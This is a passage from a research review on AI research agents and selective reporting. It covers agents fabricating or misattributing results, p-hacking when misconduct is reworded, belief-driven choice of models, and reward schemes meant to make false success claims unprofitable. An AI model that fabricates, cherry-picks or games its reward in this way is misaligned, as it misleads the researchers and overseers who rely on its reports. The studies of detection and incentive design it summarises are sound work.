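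Other studies describe more fabrication. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases examined. The figure combines the two, so it doesn't show which is more common.

The newest models did best on research integrity. The judge passed 11 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's, but none from the other six agents. The judge was GPT-6 Astra itself, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, but it also found the fewest problems in the OpenAI models' papers.

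Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, reach a similar diagnosis from 800 research runs. They argue that agents' many kinds of failure share one weakness: agents don't check what they write against what they found, or revise it when it doesn't hold up. The study covered GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and four Chinese models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max). Fei and colleagues blame the models rather than the software around them, because the same failures occurred in all eight models. But each model ran in only one software environment, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the model and the software, and better software might still catch many of these errors.

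### Agents that gave up attractive claims

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two then-unpublished papers by human researchers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model for tables relies on. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and researchers from the original papers graded the results.

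Before the experiment, the team surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick or p-hack their results, and four of eleven expected them to misreport whether an experiment had succeeded.

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no case in which an agent hid or misrepresented results to make its paper more convincing. The agents began with ambitious positive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

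In the persona project, the agent planned to show that training a model on certain traits would also change behaviour it had not been trained on. An early test found no such effect, and the agent gave up the claim. Later, it compared its method with a rival one under equal conditions and accepted the outcome, which overturned the paper's main result. On the last day it tried a new method, which also failed, and it recorded that failure too.

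In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and rejected them all. A repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

In these runs, the main agent delegated work to other agents, and in five cases one of them invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work, and it caught all five errors before the final draft. Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent, by contrast, had relied on the coding agent's summaries.

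### Negative results that came too early

The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One of their main objections was that the agents had concluded far too much from weak experiments. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked. In the second project, the agent rejected all six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on that question, called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

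The agent was honest about its data but mistook a narrow null result for a general one. It had shown only that a few versions of its idea did not work on a few small tests, yet it reported that nothing of the kind could work.

AI reviewers criticised the agents' drafts for many of the weaknesses that human experts later named. The agents responded by adding caveats, narrowing their claims and running follow-up experiments, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

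Some of the collaborators thought that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed, because they reserve that term for deceiving a judge into giving a high score. They acknowledge that the task may have pushed the agents to settle early. The agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had failed to answer the question, so a negative paper was the easiest way to turn several failed attempts into a finished product.

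Pressure to deliver something can lead an agent to report a false null result as well as a false gain. Only a gain counts as success when the agent has to raise a score, but a confident claim that an idea cannot work may also count when it has to write a paper.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That agent also ran experiments that were too small, but it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. Three main runs on two questions are a small sample. The agents had also been told that experts would grade them by the standards of a leading conference, which may have made them more careful. *ResearchArena*, another study of AI research agents, found some fabrication but also a leaning towards negative findings.

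### Two negative results that passed peer review

One of the first AI-written papers to pass peer review reported a negative result. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how The AI Scientist wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers an average score of 6.33, above the average threshold for acceptance. The team then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do in advance, so the workshop never formally accepted it.

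The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was looking for negative results. It accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had filtered the system's output by hand at each stage, for example by checking that the code correctly implemented the idea. Luo and colleagues found a strong preference for good test scores in the same version of The AI Scientist that wrote this paper. A system with that preference can evidently still write up a failure, at least when its instructions name a theme that welcomes failures.

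Trehan and Chopra's one successful attempt ended similarly. Their paper showed that a plausible method for detecting attempts to get around a model's safety rules does not work reliably, and a conference for AI-written research accepted it and 47 others out of 254 submissions. Here too, humans went through the draft with the writing agent twice, the second time to tone down claims that were too optimistic.

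Both papers show that an AI system can produce a publishable negative result. They are poor evidence of how often such systems report their failures correctly, because people chose which attempts to submit, and in one case the workshop had asked for negative results.

### What a reader can check

A reader who has only the finished paper will miss most of these problems. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of faults in research projects by the two systems they had tested. Half of the projects contained the fault in question, so the model did about as well as guessing when it was right in 51% of cases with the paper alone. Its accuracy rose to 74% when it also had the logs and code. For one of the faults, choosing a result after seeing the test scores, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. With the logs and code, the model caught 67% of the projects with that fault but also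 wrongly flagged 27% of the others.

Checking individual numbers is easier, but simply searching the agent's files for each number failed to catch around nine in ten of the unsupported ones, because most misattributed numbers do exist somewhere in those files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Of the 85 numbers it approved, 78 were correct, but it approved only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

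Such checks cover only the numbers in the paper, so they can't reveal a failed experiment that the agent left out. A reader needs the complete record of runs to find one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%.

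## P-hacking and publication bias in human and automated research

Human scientists also leave failed analyses and studies out of their papers. Researchers have measured the damage for decades and tried several remedies, so we can compare automated research with their results.

### Four small choices

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. They let the simulated researcher make common choices after seeing the data and counted how often at least one version of the analysis was significant at the 5% level.

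| Choice made after seeing the data | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Measure two related outcomes and report either one or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 participants per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or look for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and leave one out if that helps | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

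Each choice is defensible on its own, and a researcher can make all four without meaning to deceive anyone. To show this, Simmons and colleagues ran a real experiment on students. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, they found that students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger than those who heard a different song (p = 0.04). A song can't change anyone's age, but the paper would have looked normal if the researchers had left out the other measures they collected.

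### The file drawer

P-hacking distorts single studies, and publication bias then distorts the whole literature. In *The File Drawer Problem and Tolerance for Null Results* (1979), Rosenthal described the worst case, in which journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives and the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers.

Rosenthal also calculated how many hidden null results it would take to reduce a published effect to the threshold of significance. He applied this to 94 experiments on how people's expectations influence the behaviour of others. Each result can be written as a z-score, its distance from zero in standard errors. The 94 z-scores add up to about 95, and dividing by √94 gives a combined score of 9.8, far above the 1.645 needed for significance. Hidden studies with an average z-score of zero leave the sum unchanged but increase the number under the square root.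 It would take 3,263 of them to bring the combined score down to 1.645.

Assuming that unpublished studies average zero makes the literature look safer than it is if journals have already published the best results. If a treatment does nothing and journals publish the top 5% of results, the remaining studies have an average z-score of −0.11. About 500 such studies would be enough to cancel the apparent effect.

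*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed up 221 survey experiments that a US research programme had accepted and carried out, so its sample included studies that were never published. Researchers had published about 62% of the studies with strong results and 21% of those with null results. If half the studies in a field found strong results and half found null results, then at these rates about 75% of the published studies would report strong results.

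Most of the missing null results were lost before any journal could reject them. Researchers never wrote up 65% of null results, compared with 4% of strong results. Some told Franco and colleagues they had assumed nobody would publish a null result.

### What reform changed

Preregistration, or recording hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, limits the choices that Simmons and colleagues simulated. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at its effect using 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 found a significant benefit.

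In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, they could have presented many of these trials as successes. But the comparison can't prove that registration caused the change, because ordinary heart care also improved over these decades, which left less for a new treatment to add.

In a registered report, the journal reviews the question and methods and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap may come from the choice of topic, since 41 of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, some of them doubtful. But even among the 30 that tested something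 new, only 50% supported the first hypothesis.

These reforms have not changed most of the literature. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract the findings of about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Of the articles that relied on statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null results in their abstracts, and more than 90% highlighted statistically significant ones.

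### Requests that agents refuse and requests they carry out

Agents that analyse data face the same choices as human analysts. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents data from four political science studies that had found little or no effect. Across 640 sessions, the researchers varied how the prompt described the research and how hard it pushed for a significant result.

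According to the summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and the agents refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the prompt presented searching for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents stopped refusing and worked systematically through specifications (combinations of variables, samples and statistical methods). How much they inflated the estimates depended on how many choices the study's design left open.

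An agent may carry out a request that it can identify as improper if the wording is harmless enough. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do*, tested eight language models on requests for many kinds of research misconduct. When asked whether the most disguised requests involved misconduct, the models answered yes in 91% of cases, but they refused only about a third of those requests when simply given them. The 91% somewhat overstates how well the models identify misconduct, because they also flagged about a quarter of the legitimate requests.

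Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 5.9% of the requests it had recognised as improper, while the much older GPT-4o carried out 72.5%. A system prompt that told the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals of improper requests from 58% to 87%, and refusals of legitimate ones from 2% to 6%.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, separated an agent's analysis from its conclusion. They had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent ran the analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

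| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour | Runs concluding "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to select | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Eight of the 72 human teams found support, and the agents found it about as rarely with the neutral prompt. The prompt to select results barely changed either agent's estimates, but it reversed Claude Code's conclusions.

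Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the other prompt, only 8 did. But missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of those 20 runs ended in support, including at least 6 of the 8 with a rule. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with 10 under the neutral prompt.

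A written rule offers little protection if the agent can ignore it when writing the conclusion. A separate program that applied the rule to the estimates would prevent this, as in the improvement loops where the agent can't change the acceptance rule.

### Whether a stated belief is enough

These prompts were more or less open requests for selection. Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a prompt that only described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates hardly changed. Conclusions supporting this belief rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

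Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that agents' beliefs clearly affected their results on the same question. They gave some agents an anti-immigration view and others a pro-immigration view, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The anti-immigration agents tended to report negative effects and the pro-immigration agents positive ones. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views.

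The gap shrank from 0.020 to 0.008 but did not disappear when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with people's attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs also reported different results on three other questions, about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models an agent fitted, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report. In Miao and colleagues' first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same results. The gap between them grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked the final model. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.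 Because the studies used different versions of Claude too, the reason they disagree isn't settled.

Reviewers could not easily spot the selection. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final analyses, and it passed both sides at similar rates. Statistically trained human reviewers examined 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 of them, although the reviewers often disagreed. Miao and colleagues measured the gaps after excluding the analyses that failed the AI review.

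### Answers on data with no signal

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues tested whether an agent's answer changes when there is nothing to find. They took 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question, and shuffled every column separately to destroy all relationships between the columns. The shuffled data serve the same purpose as a frozen control.

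An agent built on GPT-5.2-Codex analysed each real dataset 100 times and each shuffled one 100 times. Each time, it gave a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The researchers also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the column names. In a fifth of the runs, the question came with a claim that the answer was yes, and in another fifth, with a claim that it was no.

On five datasets, the agent leaned towards yes on the real data and usually gave clearly different scores on the shuffled data. On another five, its average score on the real data was below 50, so it found no convincing effect. On the last one, about class sizes in California schools, it leaned slightly towards yes (55.8), but its scores on the real and shuffled data overlapped too much to tell the two apart. The agent therefore rarely averaged a yes that the data didn't support.

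Single runs were less reliable. The agent gave at least one yes on every real dataset, including the six where a yes was not well supported. It also sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled data. In some of these runs it misinterpreted statistical significance, and in others it p-hacked without being told to, trying several tests and relying on the one with the lowest p-value.

Asking another agent how stable a conclusion was helped little. Its estimates of how often a repeated analysis would score higher correlated only weakly with the actual frequency, at 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data.

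Pressure for a positive result can also lead to an overconfident null. Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of results and varied the instructions, with 30 responses for each combination. When they asked for the strongest possible positive reading of a large study that had found nothing, the model never changed the finding, though its tone became more positive in 90% of responses. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 responses misrepresented the result. Most called it a credible null rather than inventing an effect, even though the data could not distinguish a small effect from none.

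These rates may not hold for long. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models. By September 2026, 44% had largely disappeared, including six of the eleven about sycophancy and deception, and another 34% had weakened.

### Where the comparison with human science holds

In both human and automated p-hacking, the analyst tries many things, reports one and has some reason to prefer a positive result. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, a researcher with only four choices to exploit reached a false-positive rate of 61%, and an agent that picks one of 100 models has more freedom than that.

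Agents have no careers to protect, so they lack one of the reasons humans p-hack. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But the person who writes the prompt and decides which run to publish still has a career to protect. Training and instructions can also reward agents for positive results, and human researchers often p-hack without any conscious motive.

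An agent's complete log can include analyses that a human researcher would have forgotten. Miao and colleagues needed such logs to find out when the gap between their agents appeared. But readers can't tell from one run's log how many other runs there were. If a researcher runs an agent 20 times and deletes 19 of the logs, those runs are hidden in the same way as unpublished human studies. Franco and colleagues could count missing human studies only because one programme had kept a list of every study.

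Agents also make far more attempts. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, Claude Code estimated an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams. A 100-model run in Miao and colleagues' study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. At that price, a dishonest researcher can afford to repeat an analysis until it gives the desired answer.

An honest researcher can afford to check how unusual a result is. Miao and colleagues propose doing this with an m-value. Unlike a p-value, it keeps the data fixed and measures how often other defensible analyses would produce a result as extreme. They calculated it from 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, which they collected for about $100 from agents with positive, negative or no stated beliefs. One human analysis had reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, but its m-value was only 0.03, meaning that about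 3% of defensible analyses would produce a result that extreme.

If the human teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among statistically significant results it was 40%. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could partly reflect real differences in method, since about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had not tried.

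Agreement among 20 runs of one AI agent is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent teams, because the runs can share the same mistake. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, two statistical models fitted by Codex typically had more choices in common than two fitted by human teams (a similarity of 0.70 against 0.45). Claude Code's choices were about as varied as the humans', so runs of one agent don't always make similar choices.

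These shared leanings can spread to human researchers. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts to analyse data with the help of an agent. At each of several decisions, the agent secretly favoured one of two defensible options, selected by coin toss. The experts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, and when they later justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. If thousands of researchers use the same model, their errors may no longer be independent either.

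### Learning from a literature without null results

Even a careful agent may start from biased evidence. Suppose 20 teams test a useless drug and only the one that gets a false positive publishes. An agent that searches the literature will find one success and no failures, and may propose building on that success.

In *Dead Science Walking*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chauhan argues that automated research will worsen the literature's bias toward positive results. Chauhan measures this bias as a "null result gap", estimated at 0.60 for drug discovery, 0.56 for psychology and 0.35 for cancer biology. Automating paper retrieval, idea generation and evaluation could each increase the bias, and together multiply it by 2.18.

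The existence of a gap is well supported, but the factor of 2.18 depends on assumptions about the three stages. If the stages contribute equally, each multiplies the distortion by about 1.3. If each multiplied it by 1.1, the total would be 1.33. If one stage halved the distortion and the other two stayed at 1.3, the total would be about 0.84, so the pipeline would reduce the distortion. This could happen if the evaluator checked trial registries for unpublished results.

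Chauhan reports that the conclusion also holds with more conservative multipliers. But any three multipliers above 1 will produce amplification, so this doesn't show that the real ones are above 1. Someone would have to measure them, for instance by giving the same agent a literature with and without the null results and comparing what it proposes.

The agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study did not seem biased towards positive findings, since they rejected the hypothesis in at least 85% of runs with the neutral prompt. But this is weak evidence against Chauhan's argument, because the best-known paper on that dataset reported a null result, which the agents could have found by searching the web.

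### Why the number of attempts matters

Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in October 2026 with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

A correct proof remains correct no matter how many other attempts failed. Statistical results differ mainly in that their meaning depends on how many tests were run. If researchers tested 4,000 worthless treatments at the 5% level, they would expect about 200 significant results, all of them false positives.

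The number of attempts still matters for mathematics, because someone who sees only the 372 successes can't tell whether the model would make progress on one new problem in ten or nine in ten. The total also lets readers calculate the cost of each success and compare models. A list of the failed problems would help show which kinds of mathematics are hard for the model.

The other 3,600 or so problems produced limited null results. The model received a single prompt for most of them, so its failure is only weak evidence that they can't be solved.

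### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration works poorly when researchers use a language model to measure their data. A researcher might use one to label thousands of documents, try different prompts until the labels support a hypothesis, and then register the successful prompt. The model is always available, so nobody else can tell whether the researcher tested prompts before registering one.

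*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their analysis on current models, then register the prompts, settings, statistical test and precise criteria for eligible future models. The result that counts comes from the first eligible model released afterwards, which they could not have tried in advance.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, where the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the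 reviews and 72.7% for the diets.

They also preregistered their own experiment. Seven combinations produced a false effect on the last model before registration, and six of them failed to reproduce it on Grok 4.20, the first eligible model released afterwards.

The diet result is weaker evidence than it looks. A combination counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases. A model choosing at random would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so the next model would miss it 69% of the time by chance, close to the measured 72.7%. Testing the same model on new food diaries might have exposed as many false effects as switching models did. The review task is better evidence because a reliable classifier would not reach its threshold (calling 3% of human reviews AI-generated) by chance.

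The method misses about a quarter of the false effects, and more if the researcher chooses the prompt strategically or restricts the eligible models to one company. It can't detect an error that old and new models share. In an improvement loop, it would test whether a better prompt or scaffold also helps the next model. Failing that test wouldn't prove that the original gain was false, because some real improvements work only for one model.

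### Requiring attempts at refutation

Another proposal is to require agents to try to falsify a claim before anyone accepts it. Agents can run many tests with little effort, including ones that a person who wants the claim to be true may not think of. Readers would then see the tests the claim survived as well as the analysis that supports it.

But an instruction to refute a claim also pushes the agent towards a particular answer. When Balani and Panda told a model to be as critical as possible about a study with a clear, real effect, 29 of 30 responses wrongly cast doubt on the effect, compared with none under neutral instructions. The critical responses cited the sample size and even the consistency of the results as grounds for suspicion.

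It would be safer to specify the tests, and which results would count against the claim, before the agent starts. A separate program would then compare the results with those criteria. The agent could still suggest further objections, but each would need a new test before it could overturn the finding.

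## Rewards and tests for a correct report of no improvement

Prompts, acceptance rules and preregistration restrict an agent that gains from claiming success. A developer can also change the rewards so that the agent gains more from reporting a correct null result than from falsely claiming success.

### What a false claim has to cost

Suppose an agent ends each run by reporting either success or a null result. A claim of success earns a reward of 1, but if the claim is false and a later check catches it, the agent loses c instead. The check catches a false claim with probability q. A null report earns r.

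If the agent is sure that nothing improved, a false claim pays on average

(1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q(1 + c)

A null report earns more on average than a false claim only if q(1 + c) exceeds 1 − r, where q is the chance that the check catches a false claim, c is the penalty for a caught claim, r is the reward for a null report, and an uncaught false claim earns 1. If the check catches a quarter of false claims and a null report earns nothing, c must exceed 3. If a null report earns 0.5, c only has to exceed 1. With no penalty and no reward for a null report, a false claim never earns less on average. Reinforcement learning makes whichever report earns more on average more common, even if the agent never works this out.

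Small false gains are hard to catch, so q may be low. At q = 5%, the penalty c must exceed 19. But a noisy check will also flag some real improvements. If it flags 5% of them, the average reward for a true claim is 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 0 when c is 19, so the agent has no reason to report a real success either. However large the penalty, it can separate true claims from false ones only if the check flags false ones more often.

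Agents are also rarely sure that a gain is real. If the agent thinks its gain is real with probability g, and the check never flags a real gain, the expected reward for a claim is 1 − (1 − g) × q(1 + c). With q at 0.25, c at 4 and r at 0, claiming success has a higher expected reward than reporting no improvement whenever g is above 20%. The penalty therefore deters lies, but not all claims that the agent thinks are probably false. With c at 7, g would have to be above 50%.

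### The agent that does no work

If the reward r for a null report is above zero, an agent can receive it every time by reporting "no improvement" without running any experiments.

The developer can prevent this by mixing in planted improvements, which are tasks where the developer knows a better version exists, and subtracting m from the agent's reward each time it reports a null on one. If n is the share of null tasks, the idle agent's average reward is n × r − (1 − n) × m, which is negative when m exceeds n × r / (1 − n). With r at 0.5, m must exceed 2 if 80% of tasks are null, and 0.5 if half are.

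The reward must also make searching worthwhile. Finding a planted improvement turns a loss of m into a gain of 1, a difference of 1 + m. Suppose 20% of tasks contain a planted improvement, the agent finds half of them by searching, and m is 2. Searching then adds an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3 per task. If the developer deducts more than 0.3 per task for computing time, the agent still does better by not searching.

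An agent can game this scheme if the planted improvements are easy to recognise. If they all involve fixing an absurd setting, such as a learning rate a thousand times too high, the agent can check for such settings and report no improvement when it finds none. The planted improvements therefore need to resemble the ones the developer hopes to find.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a closely related problem in *Honesty Is a Race*. They trained two small coding models to judge Python functions, half of which contained a planted error. A model received a fixed reward for the verdict "correct", which amounts to a null report, even when it was wrong. It received a reward for the verdict "buggy" only if it gave an input on which the function failed.

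A simple ratio predicts what a model will learn: the reward for a proven bug, times the model's initial success rate at proving one, divided by the reward for answering "correct". When the ratio is below 1, answering "correct" without checking a buggy program earns more reward on average than trying to prove the bug. At a ratio of 0.95, both models ended up calling almost every buggy program correct. Across seven conditions, which also included logic problems and school maths, no run with a ratio above 1 ended that way.

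Raising the reward for finding bugs further did not keep helping. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of the correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45% and 52%, even though a false bug report received no reward. Training a model to say "buggy" more often on buggy programs also made it say so more often on correct ones. Each result comes from one run per model, but the results suggest that a developer can set too high a reward for improvements as well as for null results.

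In another run, Bottman and Oblomkov left the correct programs out of training. The model had recognised 80% of correct programs before training, but after 30 steps it recognised none. This partly supports the suspicion, raised in FixedBench, that training only on tasks that need a change teaches a model that every task needs one. The run is not a direct test, because the model gave verdicts and did not edit code.

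Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to one model's internal activations before the model was trained on logic problems. The classifier's scores still separated the two kinds of problem well after the model had stopped giving the honest verdict, so the models trained this way had not simply lost the ability to tell the answers apart.

### What economics says about self-interested testing

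Economists have studied the same incentives in drug approval. A company may know that its drug is useless and still pay for a trial in the hope of a lucky result. Tetenov (2016), *An economic theory of statistical testing*, showed that a regulator can deter such companies by setting the chance that a useless drug passes equal to the cost of the trial divided by what approval is worth to the company. Tetenov estimates that this chance should be about 15% for an average late-stage trial.

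*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a trial costs a company $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, the company loses an average of $5 million by testing a useless drug. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains an average of $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance that an effective drug passes, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

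They also estimated the average profit from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming the trials cost $50 million. The table gives the profit in millions of dollars for three amounts that approval could be worth.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Worth $1 billion | Worth $10 billion | Worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.06% | −49 | −44 | +13 |
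| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | +450 |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.9% | −1 | +444 | +4,900 |

The same standard of evidence can therefore be safe for one prize and an invitation to gamble for another.

Their main theorem concerns a regulator who doesn't know how many of the proposals are worthless. A payment scheme gives the best worst-case result if and only if nobody can expect to profit from a worthless proposal. This is because if almost all proposals are worthless, even a small expected profit on them will fill the market with bad products.

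In these schemes, the agent pays a fee to enter, and its reward is the fee multiplied by an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The wealth in PACE, the betting rule for accepting candidates, is an e-value, so a loop could charge an agent one point to submit a candidate and return the final wealth. The candidate with seven wins and three losses would return 2.1 points. Worthless candidates would return at most one point on average, so an agent could not expect to profit from submitting them, even if nobody caught it.

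*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose when to stop, and so might try to stop while they are ahead. If the reward comes at the end, worthless proposals can't profit on average if and only if the reward divided by the fee is an e-value at every possible stopping point. The developer can also give rewards at milestones. For a fee of one point, it could award 5 points when the wealth first reaches 10 and another 10 points when it reaches 20. A worthless candidate has at most a 10% chance of reaching the first level and at most a 5% chance of reaching the second, so it earns at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point on average.

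The fee matters because an extra candidate costs a loop almost nothing. If a candidate costs $1 to try and a promotion is worth $1,000, Tetenov's rule allows a false promotion only 0.1% of the time. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show that corrections for multiple tests are needed to the extent that research costs don't rise with the number of hypotheses. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed. A fee for each candidate could therefore partly replace a Bonferroni correction.

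These theorems have limits as rules for AI agents. An agent that has already practised on the test tasks can break the guarantee, so the final test needs fresh tasks. The guarantee holds for agents that maximise their average profit or are risk-averse, but not in a contest that rewards only the highest score. An agent that mistakes a lucky gain for a real one will still submit it. An agent that finds no improvement and submits nothing earns zero, however informative its search was, so the scheme deters false claims but does not reward good null results.

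The empirical evidence comes from human institutions. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, checked a model of how companies respond to the significance threshold against data on drug approvals. Fees and payments of this kind have only been proposed for AI agents.

### Paying for the gain and scoring the forecast

A simpler proposal is to ignore the agent's claim and reward it for the candidate's measured gain on fresh held-out tasks. The agent then gets zero reward on average for a worthless candidate, and exaggerating the gain in its report does not increase the reward.

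The reward must be able to go below zero. If the developer rewards positive results but doesn't penalize negative ones, a worthless candidate earns about 2 points on average when the standard error is 5 points. An agent also benefits from luck if it can submit many candidates and keep the best reward. Even with both problems fixed, a null report and a worthless candidate each earn zero on average, so a small penalty for each submitted candidate is needed to make the null report the better choice. Flawed grading remains a problem, because the same false gain will be rewarded on held-out tasks that have the same flaw.

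The developer can also ask the agent to predict the held-out gain and score the prediction with a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, under which honest forecasts score best on average. Suppose the true gain is zero and the held-out measurement has a standard error of 5 points. An agent that predicts zero has an average squared error of 5² = 25, and an agent that predicts 8 points has an average of 25 + 8² = 89. The noise adds 25 to both, so honest predictions score better on average even in a small audit, although the audit could not prove that any single prediction was false.

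The easiest way to game the forecast is to change nothing and predict zero. The developer therefore has to pay for the gain as well, for instance with

reward = gain − k × (predicted gain − measured gain)²

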